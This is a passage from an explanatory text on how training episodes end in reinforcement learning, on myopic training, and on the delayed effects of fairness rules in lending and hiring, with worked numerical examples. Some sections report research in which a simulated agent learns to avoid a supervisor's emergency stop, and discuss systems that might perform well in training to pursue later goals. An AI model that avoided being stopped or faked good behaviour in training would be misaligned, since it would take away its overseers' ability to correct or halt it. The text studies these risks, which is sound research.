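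For the robot experiments, Pardo and colleagues used PPO at γ = 0.99 with ten training runs per setting. They trained the hopping robot and a two-legged walker in episodes of 300 steps and tested them for up to a million. Bootstrapping at the time limit clearly beat standard training, even when standard training used 1,000-step episodes. After training in episodes of only 200 steps, the hopper could keep going for at least a million steps, about two hours of simulated time. In a third task, a ball had to push a cube to one target after another. Training episodes lasted 50 steps, usually enough for one target, and tests lasted 1,000. Bootstrapping again did far better than standard training.

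Reda, Tao and van de Panne (2020), in *Learning to Locomote*, found the same result with a different algorithm and simulator. The gains were largest for the two simulated animals that reached the time limit most often. This is good evidence that bootstrapping can help a program keep working beyond the time limit used in training, although the robots' repetitive movement made this easy. Hopping at step 900,000 is much like hopping at step 100, so short runs contain nearly everything that the value estimate needs. Short runs are less informative about the many delayed harms that don't resemble anything that came before them.

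### How software labels the ending

OpenAI Gym, for years the usual interface between learning programs and their tasks, did not clearly separate the two ways an episode can end, termination and truncation. Towers, Kwiatkowski and colleagues (2024) explain in *Gymnasium* that each environment in Gym's successor returns the two as separate signals. A default wrapper lets developers set the number of steps after which it truncates the run.

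The software cannot determine whether an ending is a termination or a truncation. Towers and colleagues give the example of a racing car that has to complete a set number of laps. If the finish counts as termination, it doesn't matter that the car is about to crash just past the line. If it counts as truncation, the program learns to drive as though the race continued, so it drives more slowly and safely near the end.

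Even with correct labels, a program can bootstrap from the wrong value. Zehnder (2026), in *rl-triton*, a library that computes learning targets on graphics processors, points out that training data often store episodes end to end. The entry after a truncated step then belongs to the next episode, so the calling program has to separately supply the value of the situation where the episode was cut off. A program that bootstrapped from the stored entry by mistake would miss the harm, because the next episode starts safely in A and the jump into the trap would be valued at 1 + 0.9 × 0 = 1.

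Labelling a stop as termination rather than truncation can change behaviour even when the reward is always zero. In *The Geometry of Learning to Avoid Interventions*, Pronovost, Khetarpal and Srinivasa (2026) fine-tuned a simulated lunar lander while a simulated supervisor could press an emergency stop. The stop carried no reward or penalty, so the lander should have kept its original behaviour. But when they marked each stop as termination, the lander learned to avoid being stopped, and its landing success rate collapsed. They attribute this to termination removing all later reward, which acts as a large penalty. Marking the stop as truncation avoids this by keeping γV(s′) in the target.

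The same reasoning suggests a worse case for delayed harm. If the rewards after a mistake are negative, a false ending leaves them out. Suppose a supervisor halts the workshop's program whenever the pump starts to leak, and the procedure records each halt as termination. Then the program never counts the damage the leak does later.

### Where bootstrapping stops helping

The procedure learns its value estimate from the training runs. If the workshop's five-week episodes all begin with a freshly serviced pump, no run reaches the seizure in week ten, so the data don't show that a pump neglected for five weeks is worth less than a serviced one. The procedure can therefore learn to skip the service even if it treats every time limit correctly.

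Pardo and colleagues say that bootstrapping needs reliable predictions and enough exploration, and suggest varying the starting situations. If some of the workshop's episodes began with a pump already five weeks overdue, those runs would reach week ten. The estimate for a neglected pump would fall, and runs that stop at week five would use the lower value in their last target. So a program can learn about a harm that takes longer than any single episode to appear, if the episodes overlap and the program can observe how overdue the pump is.

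However, varied starts make learning harder. In Reda and colleagues' experiments, a two-legged walker scored about 2,460 when trained and tested from nearly identical starting poses. When tested from the widest range of poses, it scored about 585 if it had trained on that range and about 10 if it had not. A designer also has to know which unusual starts to include, and the most important ones may be situations nobody has seen yet.

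Resetting a simulator makes this worse. In Gymnasium, the reset command returns the environment to an initial state, which repairs any damaged pump at no cost. This doesn't harm learning if the value estimate already accounts for the damage. If it doesn't, the reset removes evidence the program could have learned from. Once deployed, the program will have to keep using the pump in whatever condition it has left it.

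### A penalty inherited from the last episode

Some settings don't fully reset between episodes, so actions in one episode affect the next. *Open Problems with Myopia*, an essay on AI safety, illustrates this with a button that gives a reward of +1 in the current episode and −10 in the next.

A learner that receives a separate score for each episode always presses. If the previous episode left it a penalty of −10, pressing scores −9 and refraining scores −10. If not, pressing scores +1 and refraining scores 0. Pressing is better by 1 in both cases, because the inherited −10 looks to the learner like a fixed starting condition.

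Over ten episodes, pressing every time earns 10 × 1 and loses 9 × 10, for a total of −80, and the tenth press takes another 10 from the eleventh episode. Never pressing gives a total of 0. The learner would score +1 in the first episode and −9 in each one after that, and someone who saw only the later scores might think the task was hard.

Scoring all ten episodes together removes most of the damage. The best plan is then to press only in the tenth episode, for a total of +1, because the −10 penalty for that press falls in the eleventh, which isn't scored. Moving the cut-off later moves the problem with it, unless the procedure treats the cut-off as truncation and has a value estimate that includes the −10.

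### Short training episodes and short-run goals

A system trained on short episodes may still pursue results that come after them. *Open Problems with Myopia* distinguishes myopic training, which rewards only short-run results, from myopic cognition, in which the system itself pursues only short-run results, and argues that the first may produce the second but does not guarantee it. The difference matters to researchers who hope to use short horizons as a safety measure. The essay argues for systems that reliably press a button for immediate reward, because refraining means giving up that reward for more later, as a system would also do if it behaved well in training to gain something afterward.

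Training can reward a longer horizon than its designers intended. *Scheming AIs* (2023), a report on whether AI systems might fake good behaviour in training to gain power, defines the "incentivized episode" as the period over which training pushes a model to optimise. This may differ from the period a designer would naturally call an episode.

Krueger, Maharaj and Leike (2020), in *Hidden Incentives for Auto-induced Distributional Shift*, demonstrated such a difference. They used a version of the prisoner's dilemma in which a program plays each round against its own previous move. Defecting raises the program's reward in the current round but lowers it in the next. With γ = 0, the program should always defect. Some learning methods did, but Q-learning, a standard method, sometimes learned to cooperate. So did programs trained with an added outer loop that periodically replaces the worst-scoring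 learners with copies of the best.

The button example shows how the outer loop can do this. After a few episodes, learners that press the button score −9 and those that refrain score 0. The outer loop copies those that refrain, even though each learner's own training counts only a single episode. Krueger and colleagues removed the effect in their simple tests by rotating learners through separate copies of the environment, so that no learner faced the results of its own earlier actions. In the button example, this rotation would bring the pressing back. The carryover between episodes prevents harm here, though in other settings it could reward it.

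Even if no reward leaked between episodes, another reason for doubt would remain. Training adjusts a system according to what it does within the episode. During the episode, a system that pursues only the episode's reward can act just like one that behaves well now for the sake of a later goal, and both then get the same score. *Scheming AIs* describes two ways the later goal could arise. It could appear for reasons unrelated to training and only afterwards motivate good performance, or training could favour it because it motivates good performance.

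*Open Problems with Myopia* adds that even a system that counts only the current episode might refrain from pressing. If it reasons exactly as its predecessor did, then either both press and it scores −9, or both refrain and it scores 0, so refraining is worth 9 within the episode. A standard causal reasoner would object that the predecessor has already acted. The essay acknowledges that nobody has yet defined myopic cognition precisely. It also describes some of its own scenarios as unlikely, for example because an internal goal of doing well in training seems more complicated than most ordinary training objectives.

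These arguments show that a system trained on short episodes can still be influenced by later consequences, but they give little indication of how often this happens. Episode length alone therefore can't establish that a system ignores later consequences. A team that relies on a system ignoring them should test it in a setting where its actions do have later consequences, as Krueger and colleagues did.

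### A bonus at the end of each session

Online services meet the button's problem in ordinary business. They record use in sessions, such as one visit to a shop, and a session makes a convenient training episode because it is short. Mazoure, Mineiro and colleagues (2021), in *Improving Long-Term Metrics in Recommendation Systems using Short-Horizon Reinforcement Learning*, split a shop's monthly sales per user into three factors:

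$$\frac{\text{sales}}{\text{month}} = \frac{\text{sales}}{\text{recommendation}} \times \frac{\text{recommendations}}{\text{session}} \times \frac{\text{sessions}}{\text{month}}$$

A myopic recommender raises the first factor even if the other two fall. One trained on whole sessions can still lower the third. In their example, a customer might visit up to five times in a month. The session-trained recommender makes a sale at every visit but never shows products the customer might want later, so it loses two of the five visits. It was trained as if each session were independent, but each session affected whether the next one would happen.

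Treating the whole month as one episode would include this effect, but the amount of data needed grows with episode length. Mazoure and colleagues' alternative, Short Horizon Policy Improvement, keeps the short episodes. It first uses logs from the existing recommender, μ, to estimate V^μ(x), the long-term reward that follows from each situation x while μ stays in charge. It then trains a new policy on stretches of k steps, long enough to span a session, and adds the estimate at the end as a bonus:

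$$\sum_{m=0}^{k-1} \gamma^m r_{t+m} + \gamma^k V^{\mu}(x_{t+k})$$

This is the truncation target with k rewards instead of one. Setting the bonus to zero makes the end of the session a true ending again. In the button example, the bonus would be 10 lower after pressing than after refraining. Without discounting, pressing would score 1 − 10 = −9, compared with 0 for refraining, so a learner that still trains one episode at a time would stop pressing.

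Mazoure and colleagues tested the method on logged data and in simulators but did not deploy it live. The most realistic test used a simulator fitted to 120,000 interactions by 10,000 users of a real service over three weeks. The long-term reward was the likelihood that a user would renew a subscription.

| Policy | Average long-term reward (higher is better) |
|---|---|
| Existing recommender | −0.69 ± 0.30 |
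| Myopic learner | −1.53 ± 0.03 |
| Standard reinforcement learning from logs | −1.02 ± 0.29 |
| Myopic learner with reweighted data | −0.98 ± 0.04 |
| Short Horizon Policy Improvement | −0.29 ± 0.21 |

Only the new method scored better on average than the recommender that had produced the logs. In a public shopping simulator, its lead was less certain, at 0.33 ± 0.17 against 0.25 ± 0.15 for the runner-up. Its score there fell to 0.02 when it was trained on clicks instead of the long-term reward, so the bonus helped little when it predicted the wrong quantity.

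The bonus also has the limits of any value estimate. It predicts what happens under the old recommender, starting from situations that the old recommender reached. In a simulator of HIV treatment, the method learned more from logs of random treatment than from logs of a policy closer to the best one. Mazoure and colleagues describe this as an instability in learning from experts. A service with a cautious, consistent recommender may therefore have poor data for estimating the effects of an unusual choice. The method also assumes that users' preferences stay fixed over the period, and Mazoure and colleagues leave changing preferences to future work.

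## How a fair lending rule can lower a group's credit scores

A static fairness criterion constrains how decisions fall across groups on a single date, so it misses later harm, much as an objective that stops at the end of an episode can. *Delayed Impact of Fair Machine Learning* (Liu, Dean and colleagues, 2018) shows that a criterion meant to protect a disadvantaged group can lower the group's average credit score, even where a lender interested only in profit would have raised it.

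### A single round of loans

The model has two groups, A (the disadvantaged one) and B. Every applicant has a credit score x, and π(x) is the share of a group's members who have that score. The chance of repaying a loan, ρ(x), rises with the score. It does not depend on the group, so two applicants with the same score are equally likely to repay. For a loan to someone with score x, the lender's expected profit u and the borrower's expected change in score Δ are

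$$u(x) = u_+\,\rho(x) + u_-\,(1-\rho(x)), \qquad \Delta(x) = c_+\,\rho(x) + c_-\,(1-\rho(x))$$

Here u₊ is the profit on a repaid loan and u₋ the loss on a default, while c₊ and c₋ are the points that the borrower gains or loses. If the lender gives loans to a fraction τ(x) of the group's applicants at each score, the group's mean score changes by

$$\Delta\mu = \sum_x \pi(x)\,\tau(x)\,\Delta(x)$$

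Applicants who are refused keep their old score and add nothing to this sum.

Liu and colleagues compare three rules. In each of them the lender makes as much profit as it can, and the rules differ only in the constraint on it:

- Under profit alone there is no constraint, so the lender lends to everyone with a positive u(x).
- Under demographic parity, the lender must give loans to the same share of each group.
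- Under equal opportunity, it must give loans to the same share of the people in each group who would repay. Nobody knows in advance who these people are, but the lender can estimate their number from ρ(x).

The two fairness criteria generally require a different score cut-off for each group, and Liu and colleagues note that this may face legal challenges. They also prove that, for any given lending rate, lending to a group's highest scorers is best for both the lender and the group's mean score. The share of group A that gets a loan is therefore enough to describe a rule's effect on A.

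The same model also applies, with different u and Δ, to a college that admits students by a preparedness score and to an advertiser whose messages put off people who were only mildly interested in the product.

### Two break-even points

Suppose repayment adds 75 points to a borrower's credit score and default removes 150. A borrower who repays with probability ρ gains 75ρ − 150(1 − ρ) = 225ρ − 150 points on average, which is positive when ρ is above 2/3. If the lender earns 1 unit on a repaid loan and loses 4 on a default, its expected profit is 5ρ − 4, which is positive only when ρ is above 0.8. A loan would raise the scores of applicants with ρ between 2/3 and 0.8 on average, but the lender would rather refuse them.

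The example needs three kinds of applicant:

| Chance of repaying | Per 100 people in A | Per 100 people in B | Lender's expected profit per loan | Borrower's expected score change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 20 | 80 | +0.5 | +52.5 |
| 0.7 | 30 | 0 | −0.5 | +7.5 |
| 0.4 | 50 | 20 | −2 | −60 |

A lender that maximizes profit alone lends only to people in the top row, who make up 20% of group A and 80% of group B. The mean score rises by 0.2 × 52.5 = 10.5 points in A and by 0.8 × 52.5 = 42 points in B.

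### The outcome curve

Liu and colleagues plot the change in a group's mean score against the share of the group that gets a loan, and call the result the outcome curve. For group A it runs through these points:

| Share of A that gets a loan | Change in A's mean score | What happens there |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0 | Nobody borrows |
| 20% | +10.5 | Profit alone |
| 50% | +12.75 | Highest point |
| 53.75% | +10.5 | Same result as profit alone |
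| 71.25% | 0 | Harm threshold |
| 80% | −5.25 | |
| 100% | −17.25 | Everybody borrows |

The curve rises and then falls because the lender lends to people with the highest scores first, so each additional borrower gains less than the one before. After 50%, the next borrowers have a 0.4 chance of repaying and lose 60 points on average.

A rule causes active harm if it lowers the group's mean score, which happens here when more than 71.25% of A receive loans. It causes relative harm if the mean ends up lower than it would under a lender that seeks only profit. This happens above 53.75%, and also below 20%, where people who would have gained from a loan don't get one. For example, lending to 60% of A raises the mean by 6.75 points, which is 3.75 points less than under the profit-seeking lender.

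### How the size of the group decides the result

Demographic parity requires one lending rate for both groups, and the lender looks for the most profitable one. Raising the common rate a little adds the next applicant in line from each group. Writing x_A and x_B for the scores of those applicants and g_A and g_B for the groups' shares of the population, the lender gains from a higher rate as long as

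$$g_A\,u(x_A) + g_B\,u(x_B) > 0$$

Among 1,000 applicants, 150 of them from A, each percentage point increase in the common approval rate above 50% adds 1.5 borrowers from A and 8.5 from B. The lender expects to lose 2 on each of these added borrowers from A and earn 0.5 on each from B. The total expected gain of 4.25 exceeds the expected loss of 3, so the lender keeps raising the rate until it reaches 80%, where B runs out of good applicants. By then, 30 of every 100 people in A have received loans on which they will probably default. These loans lower the group's mean score change by 18 points, from +12.75 to −5.25.

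If 300 of the 1,000 applicants belong to A, the same percentage point costs the lender 6 and earns it 3.5. The lender therefore stops at 50%, and A's mean score rises by 12.75. The lender's choice switches when A makes up 20% of the population. A small group is at more risk under parity because the lender loses little on bad loans to it compared with what it earns by keeping the good loans to everyone else.

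Equal opportunity works with expected repayers instead of applicants. Of 100 people in A, 18 + 21 + 20 = 59 would repay, and of 100 in B, 72 + 8 = 80 would. Under profit alone the lender reaches 18 of the 59, or 31%, and 72 of the 80, or 90%, and equal opportunity requires these two percentages to match. With ρ̄ for a group's average chance of repaying, the lender gains from a higher common percentage as long as

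$$g_A\,\bar\rho_A\,\frac{u(x_A)}{\rho(x_A)} + g_B\,\bar\rho_B\,\frac{u(x_B)}{\rho(x_B)} > 0$$

The formula divides by ρ because the lender has to make more than one loan to find one more repayer. When it lends to half of A, it reaches 39 of the 59 repayers per 100 people, or 66%. Reaching one more percentage point takes another 0.59 repayers. If each new borrower has a 0.4 chance of repaying, the lender has to make about 1.5 more loans, which costs it 2.95. One more percentage point in B earns it 0.44 per 100 people.

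If A has 150 of the 1,000 applicants, the lender would lose 4.4 and gain 3.8 by lending further, so it stops there and A's mean score rises by 12.75. If A has 100, the lender would lose 2.95 and gain 4, so it continues until it reaches 90% of the repayers in both groups. In A, that is 53.1 of the 59 repayers. To reach the 14.1 more repayers it needs, the lender makes another 35.25 loans, each with a 0.4 chance of repayment. A's lending rate rises to about 85%, and the change in its mean score becomes 12.75 − 0.3525 × 60 = −8.4.

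| A's share of the population | Demographic parity: share of A that gets a loan, change in mean | Equal opportunity: share of A that gets a loan, change in mean |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 80%, −5.25 | 85%, −8.4 |
| 15% | 80%, −5.25 | 50%, +12.75 |
| 30% | 50%, +12.75 | 50%, +12.75 |

In the first row, equal opportunity does more damage than parity. A third of A's expected repayers are among the applicants who are more likely to default than repay, so a lender that has to accept 90% of the expected repayers must accept most of those applicants too.

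In the last row, B gains less, which A's column doesn't show. To reach a common rate of 50%, the lender cuts its lending to B from 80% to 50%, and B's mean rises by 26.25 points instead of 42. The lender refuses 30 more of every 100 people in B, each of whom had a 90% chance of repaying.

### What holds in general

Liu and colleagues prove that a lender that only maximizes profit causes no active harm if every loan it wants to make is also good for the borrower on average. In the lending model, this condition holds when the lender needs a higher chance of repayment to break even than the borrower does, as with 0.8 for the lender and 2/3 for the borrower. They think this is usually realistic, since a bank loses the amount it lent if the borrower defaults but earns only the interest if the borrower repays.

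The guarantee no longer holds when the condition fails. Suppose a lender charges so much that it earns 2 on a repaid loan and loses only 1 on a default. It breaks even on borrowers with a 1/3 chance of repaying and lends to everyone in A, and the group's mean falls by 17.25 points without any fairness rule. Harm isn't certain when the condition fails, because the gains of strong borrowers can still outweigh the losses of weak ones. But to the extent that real profit-seeking lenders resemble this one, the comparison with profit alone makes them look better than they are.

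Demographic parity and equal opportunity can each raise a disadvantaged group's mean score, leave it unchanged or lower it. Demographic parity can cause active harm whenever the approval rate the lender would choose for B exceeds A's harm threshold. In the example, these are 80% and 71.25%, so parity does cause harm if A is a small enough part of the population. The test for equal opportunity is the same, except that B's rate is first converted into the rate for A that reaches the same share of repayers, which is 85% here.

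Liu and colleagues found settings where parity harms and equal opportunity helps, and others where the reverse is true, so neither criterion is always better. They prove a ranking under three conditions: the two groups' score distributions are identical except that A's is shifted downwards, the chance of repaying rises linearly with the score, and lending to everyone in A who scores above the group's average would raise A's mean score. Equal opportunity then avoids active harm wherever parity does, and also for some population shares where parity doesn't.

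Equal opportunity can also lead to too little lending. The following numbers fit a small example from Liu and colleagues. Of 100 people in A, 80 are certain to repay and 20 have a 0.2 chance of repaying. Of 100 in B, 90 are certain to repay and 10 have a 0.6 chance. A lender that breaks even at a repayment chance of 0.8 lends to 80% of A and 90% of B, so A is worse off by the usual measure. But the lender reaches 80 of A's 84 expected repayers, or 95%, and 90 of B's 96, or 94%, so equal opportunity treats A as the favoured group. If A is a minority, the lender gives up the least profit by cutting its lending to A from 80% to 78.75%, and the additional people refused would all have repaid. The cause is the inequality within A, whose weaker applicants are so unlikely to repay that they add very little to the number of expected repayers. Demographic parity can't cause this problem when profit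 alone would give loans to a larger share of B than of A, because it then never reduces lending to A.

Softer versions of the criteria can also raise or lower a group's mean score. Liu and colleagues let the lender miss the target but subtract from its profit a penalty that grows with the gap between the groups. In the main example with A at 15%, suppose the penalty per applicant is λ times the gap in lending rates. With λ = 0.2, the lender lends to 50% of A and still to 80% of B, and A's mean score rises by 12.75. With λ = 0.35, it closes the gap completely and A's mean score falls by 5.25. The moderate penalty is better for A here than a strict rule, but a regulator who looked only at the gap would prefer the stronger penalty.

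### The test on credit scores from 2003

Liu and colleagues tested whether this kind of harm could occur with a real distribution of scores, using a sample of 301,536 TransUnion TransRisk scores from 2003. These scores range from 300 to 850. The data come from a 2007 report to the US Congress, in which the Federal Reserve found that credit scores predict risk within all major demographic groups. Liu and colleagues compared black and non-Hispanic white borrowers and used national figures to set their population shares at 18% and 82%. They counted people as defaulting if they fell at least 90 days behind on at least one account in the following 18 to 24 months. The example above uses the score changes from this test, +75 for repayment and −150 for default.

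Liu and colleagues ran two versions. When a default cost the bank four times what a repaid loan earned, demographic parity pushed lending to black borrowers past the harm threshold, and their expected mean score fell. Maximizing profit alone and equal opportunity caused no active harm and had similar effects on black borrowers' scores. When a default cost ten times as much as a repaid loan earned, none of the three rules caused active harm. The bank then breaks even only if a borrower's chance of repaying is 10/11, or about 91%, so it is much more cautious than borrowers need it to be. Liu and colleagues suggest that fairness criteria may do more good in such cases.

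The test shows that parity can cause harm even when the distribution of scores is real. It is weaker evidence about how parity would affect actual borrowers, because only the scores and repayment rates are data. The bank, its decisions and the changes in score are assumptions, and they can determine whether parity helps or harms the group. In the constructed example, lending to 80% of A leads to 51 repayments and 29 defaults per 100 people. If each repayment raises a borrower's score by 75 points, the group's mean score falls only if each default lowers a score by more than about 132 points. Parity therefore harms the group if the drop is 150 points but helps it if the drop is 120.

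The repayment rates measure how people handled the accounts they had. Someone who takes on an additional loan may be more likely to fall behind than before. If so, the test underestimates the harm from lending too much.

The population shares are also a choice. *The Delayed Societal Cost of Unfairness* (Valdrighi, Valera and Raimundo, 2026) uses the same source but takes the shares from the data, which gives 12% for black borrowers and 88% for white borrowers. In the constructed example, a smaller change than this, from 15% to 10%, makes equal opportunity harmful instead of helpful.

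### What the model leaves out

One possible objection is that the model treats refusals as harmless. Liu and colleagues reply that a refused application may lower a person's score a little, but far less than a default does. They add that denied opportunity still appears as a growing gap between the groups, as when lending for profit alone raises A's mean score by 10.5 points and B's by 42. Their formula can also include the effect of refusals through an added term for people who don't get loans. The results then still hold if the benefit of a loan over a refusal rises with a borrower's score, and if lending for profit alone still doesn't lower the group's mean score.

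The second of these conditions matters. Suppose each refusal in the main example lowers an applicant's score by r points. Lending for profit alone refuses 80% of A and changes the group's mean score by 10.5 − 0.8r. Parity at a lending rate of 80% changes it by −5.25 − 0.2r. Profit alone lowers the mean once r exceeds about 13 points, and beyond about 26 points, A's mean falls less under parity than under profit alone. A refused credit inquiry probably lowers a score by much less than that. The drop might be that large if the refusal sends someone to a far more expensive lender, or if they lose a job because they can't repair their car.

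The model also stops after one round. Liu and colleagues defend this by saying that designers usually know when they will next evaluate and perhaps redesign a system, and that over longer periods the wider economy may matter more than the lender's choices. The mathematics allows more rounds, and other researchers have since built models that include them. The defence is reasonable for a study of whether harm can occur, but less convincing for a lender, because borrowers who lost points apply again with lower scores whether or not anyone has redesigned the system.

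Valdrighi and colleagues let every applicant return once and face the same cut-offs again, and they find that the lender's short horizon can make it too cautious. For example, a lender might expect to break even on an applicant whose chance of repaying is exactly 0.8. Suppose repaying would raise that chance to 0.9 and defaulting would lower it to 0.6. The lender would then expect to earn 0.5 on a second loan after a repayment, and would refuse a second loan after a default. The first loan therefore adds 0.8 × 0.5 = 0.4 to the lender's expected earnings in the second round, while refusing it adds nothing. Since the lender loses very little on applicants just below 0.8, it would earn more over the two rounds by accepting some of them too.

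From this they derive a general result about lenders that weigh fairness against their own losses. Suppose fairness means improving the position of the worse-off group, and accepting a disadvantaged applicant at the break-even point leads to smaller later losses for the lender on that person than refusing would. Then, if a lender gives fairness zero or very little weight, some larger weight would be at least as good for both sides in the second round and strictly better for one. If fairness instead means equal rates, the lender may also turn away good applicants from the other group, and the result then holds only if the lender's gains on the disadvantaged group exceed the losses this causes.

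However, a lender's later gain doesn't prove that borrowers gained. Valdrighi and colleagues show this for lenders that judge themselves by the accuracy of their decisions, counting both loans to defaulters and refusals of people who would have repaid as errors. Suppose each error counts as 1 and an applicant has an even chance of repaying, so the lender's expected error is 0.5 whether it lends or refuses. If it lends, a repayment leaves the applicant's chance of repaying the next loan at 0.5, but a default lowers it to 0.3. The lender then refuses the defaulter and is wrong only 30% of the time, so its expected error in the second round, averaged over both outcomes, is 0.4. The error falls only because defaulting leaves the borrower worse off and therefore easier to predict, as with the weaker group in Perdomo and colleagues' model.

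If a lender systematically underestimates group A's scores, it lends too little to A under all three rules. For equal opportunity, this holds only if the lender also underestimates the share of A's repayers it reaches. Liu and colleagues conclude that such underestimates narrow the range of cases in which fairness criteria cause harm and widen the range in which they improve on profit alone. In the example with A at 15%, suppose the lender believes the weakest applicants have a 0.2 chance of repaying, when the true chance is 0.4. It expects to lose 3 on each of these loans instead of 2, so under parity it stops at 50%, and A's mean score rises by 12.75 instead of falling by 5.25.

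The evidence for the population in this test suggests that lenders overestimate how reliably black borrowers repay. According to the Daily Herald, the Federal Reserve found that black borrowers had "consistently higher incidences of bad performance" than their scores predicted. This doesn't settle how able they were to repay, because if they paid higher interest on similar loans, the terms may have caused some of the defaults. But anyone who defends a fairness criterion by arguing that scores are too low has to show this for the lender and the group in question.

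Finally, the mean change in score hides differences between individuals. Of 100 people in A, 2 default under profit alone, 11 default at the lending rate of 50% that is best for the group, and 29 default at 80%. Moving from the profit-only rate to 50% raises the mean by only 2.25 points. It gives 21 more people a loan they repay and lowers the scores of 9 more people by 150 points each. Liu and colleagues leave such individual outcomes to future work, and the outcome curve doesn't show whether the gains justify the losses.

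### Lending for the group's benefit

If the aim is to improve a group's position, a lender could pursue it directly. Liu and colleagues propose choosing the lending policy that raises A's mean score the most, subject to a limit δ on how much profit the lender gives up:

$$\max_{\tau_A}\ \Delta\mu_A(\tau_A) \quad \text{subject to} \quad \mathcal{U}^{\max} - \mathcal{U}(\tau_A) < \delta$$

Here 𝒰 is the lender's expected profit and 𝒰^max is its profit without constraints. The solution is again a score cut-off. The lender sets it to reach the top of the outcome curve if its budget allows, and otherwise to get as close as it can.

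In the main example, the curve peaks at a lending rate of 50%. Raising the rate from 20% to 50% takes 30 more loans per 100 people in A, at an expected loss of 0.5 each, or 15 in total. If the lender accepts a loss of only 6, it can make 12 of these loans. The rate is then 32%, and the mean score rises by 11.4 points.

This policy doesn't depend on B or on the size of either group, so the lender has no reason to make bad loans in A to protect good ones in B, or to refuse good applicants in B. With 1,000 applicants, 150 of them from A, the expected results are:

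| Rule | Lender's profit | Change in A's mean | Change in B's mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| Profit alone | 355 | +10.5 | +42 |
| Demographic parity | 242.5 | −5.25 | +42 |
| Equal opportunity | 242 | +12.75 | +31 |
| Best outcome for A | 332.5 | +12.75 | +42 |

The last rule matches the best result for A and costs the lender a fifth as much as equal opportunity. But it leaves the groups unequal. Half of A gets loans, compared with 80% of B, and the gap between their mean scores grows by about 29 points, compared with 18 under equal opportunity. Someone who wants equal treatment or a smaller gap has grounds to reject the rule even if every number in the table is right.

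The estimated repayment chances may also be wrong. The estimate for the middle applicants in A is 0.7, barely above the borrowers' break-even point of 2/3. If the true figure is 0.6, each of them loses 15 points on average from a loan. The policy still lends to all 30, and A's mean rises by 6 points instead of 12.75. That is a smaller rise than under profit alone, so an error of ten percentage points in one estimate is enough to make a rule designed to benefit the group cause it relative harm. Liu and colleagues accept that regulation based on such a rule is only as good as the outcome model behind it, and they list robustness to errors in that model as a topic for further work.

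In *The Long Arc of Fairness*, Schwöbel and Remmers (2022) welcome the proposal because it works backwards from an ethical goal, but they point out that the function Δ is hard to construct in practice. It requires data that follow people over time, which machine learning researchers seldom have and which raise privacy problems when collected. They also doubt that companies with short time horizons would adopt this kind of modelling, and expect it to suit public institutions better.

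When the formula for Δ is unknown, an algorithm can learn from records instead. *Enforcing Delayed-Impact Fairness Guarantees* (2022) proposes one that uses past observations of what happened to people after an existing system made predictions about them. A lender's records show how borrowers' scores changed after it made them loans, but not how a loan would have changed the scores of the people it refused. In the example, those people are the 30 applicants in every 100 on whom the best policy for A depends.

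## What happens when lending and hiring decisions are repeated

A lender's decisions this year change the circumstances of many people it could lend to next year. Some will have repaid a loan, some will have defaulted, and some will have stopped applying. People who expect a refusal may not build the skills or savings that would get them accepted. Because of these effects, a rule that looks good at one point in time can be harmful later, or the reverse.

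### A loan that pays in the second round

The lender in the last section's example earns 1 on a repaid loan and loses 4 on a default, so it would lose 0.05 on average by lending to an applicant with a 0.79 chance of repaying. As before, suppose that repaying raises the chance to 0.9, which makes a second loan worth 0.5, and that the lender refuses anyone who defaulted. The first loan then brings an expected later gain of 0.79 × 0.5 = 0.395. With a discount factor γ per round, lending pays if

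$$0.395\,\gamma > 0.05, \quad\text{or}\quad \gamma > 0.127$$

If a round is a year, refusing the loan is right only if the lender values a euro next year at less than 13 cents today. The refusal also hurts the borrower, because the loan would raise their score by about 28 points on average, using the earlier score changes (+75 for repayment, −150 for default).

If repaying a first loan raises everyone's chance of repaying the next to 0.9, counting the second round without discounting lowers the lender's cut-off from 0.8 to about 0.73. Borrowers break even at 2/3, so the additional loans still help both sides on average. With more rounds, the cut-off falls further. If borrowers who repay once keep the 0.9 chance and return every year until they default, then at γ = 0.95 the lender profits from a first loan to anyone with a chance above about 0.48. About half the people near that cut-off default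 on their first loan, and the lender recovers its losses from the other half.

### Where a group's qualifications settle

In 2020 Xueru Zhang and colleagues studied how a group's share of qualified people changes over many rounds. Lear and Zhang (2025), in *A Causal Lens for Learning Long-term Fair Policies*, describe this approach as judging decisions by the equilibrium each group's qualifications reach.

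Suppose 90% of the people who can repay this year can also repay next year. Among those who can't, 30% become able to repay if they get a loan, perhaps because it pays for training, and 10% if they don't. A lender that gives loans to 20% of the people who can't repay moves a fraction u = 0.14 of them across each year. The share able to repay settles where the flows in and out are equal:

$$q^* = \frac{u}{u + 0.1}$$

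This gives 58%. If a fairness rule makes the lender accept 60% of these people instead, u rises to 0.22 and the share settles at 69%.

Now suppose that borrowers who can't repay are left in debt, so only 10% of them become able to repay, compared with 30% of the people refused. The same rule then lowers the equilibrium from 72% to 64%. Zhang and colleagues also concluded that a static fairness criterion can reduce or increase inequality, depending on what drives changes in qualification. In both versions of the example, only about 30% of the eventual change appears in the first year, so an early check would greatly understate it.

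### Skills that people acquire in response

People may also change before they apply. The economists Stephen Coate and Glenn Loury modelled this for hiring in 1993. In their model, employers can't see who is qualified, and workers decide whether to become qualified based on how much it would improve their chance of getting a job.

Suppose employers use a test that 40% of qualified people clearly pass, while the other 60% get an unclear result. Of unqualified people, 20% get an unclear result and 80% clearly fail. The cost of becoming qualified is spread evenly across people, from zero to the full value of the job. The share of people who become qualified then equals the amount by which qualifying raises their chance of being hired.

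| | Employer hires people with unclear results | Employer refuses them |
|---|---|---|
| Qualified people hired | 100% | 40% |
| Unqualified people hired | 20% | 0% |
| Share of the group that qualifies | 80% | 40% |
| Qualified people among the unclear results | 92% | 67% |

An employer that hires only people with at least an 80% chance of being qualified will find its practice confirmed by the data on both groups. Two groups of equal ability can therefore remain 80% and 40% qualified indefinitely, and the employer will never learn from the data that it caused the difference.

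Suppose a quota now makes the employer hire 84% of each group, the rate at which it already hires the favoured group. To reach that rate in the other group, it must hire all the qualified people and 73% of the unqualified. Qualifying then raises a person's chance of being hired by only 27 percentage points, so only 27% qualify next time, and the employer has to hire still more unqualified people. The process settles with 20% of the group qualified, half the original share. An outcome with 80% qualified in both groups would also satisfy the quota, but this group doesn't reach it when it starts with 40% qualified. Coate and Loury likewise found that affirmative action can either end employers' low expectations of a group or confirm them.

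Lily Hu and Yiling Chen proposed a way to avoid this problem in 2018. Their model has a temporary job market followed by a permanent one. As Lear and Zhang summarise it, unequal access to resources leads groups to invest differently, which reinforces the unequal outcomes. Hu and Chen apply the parity rule only to entry into the temporary market. Employers in the permanent market hire on each worker's record, so workers still benefit from having skills. Under some market conditions, the rule leaves both groups better off and can eventually end.

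### Groups that leave

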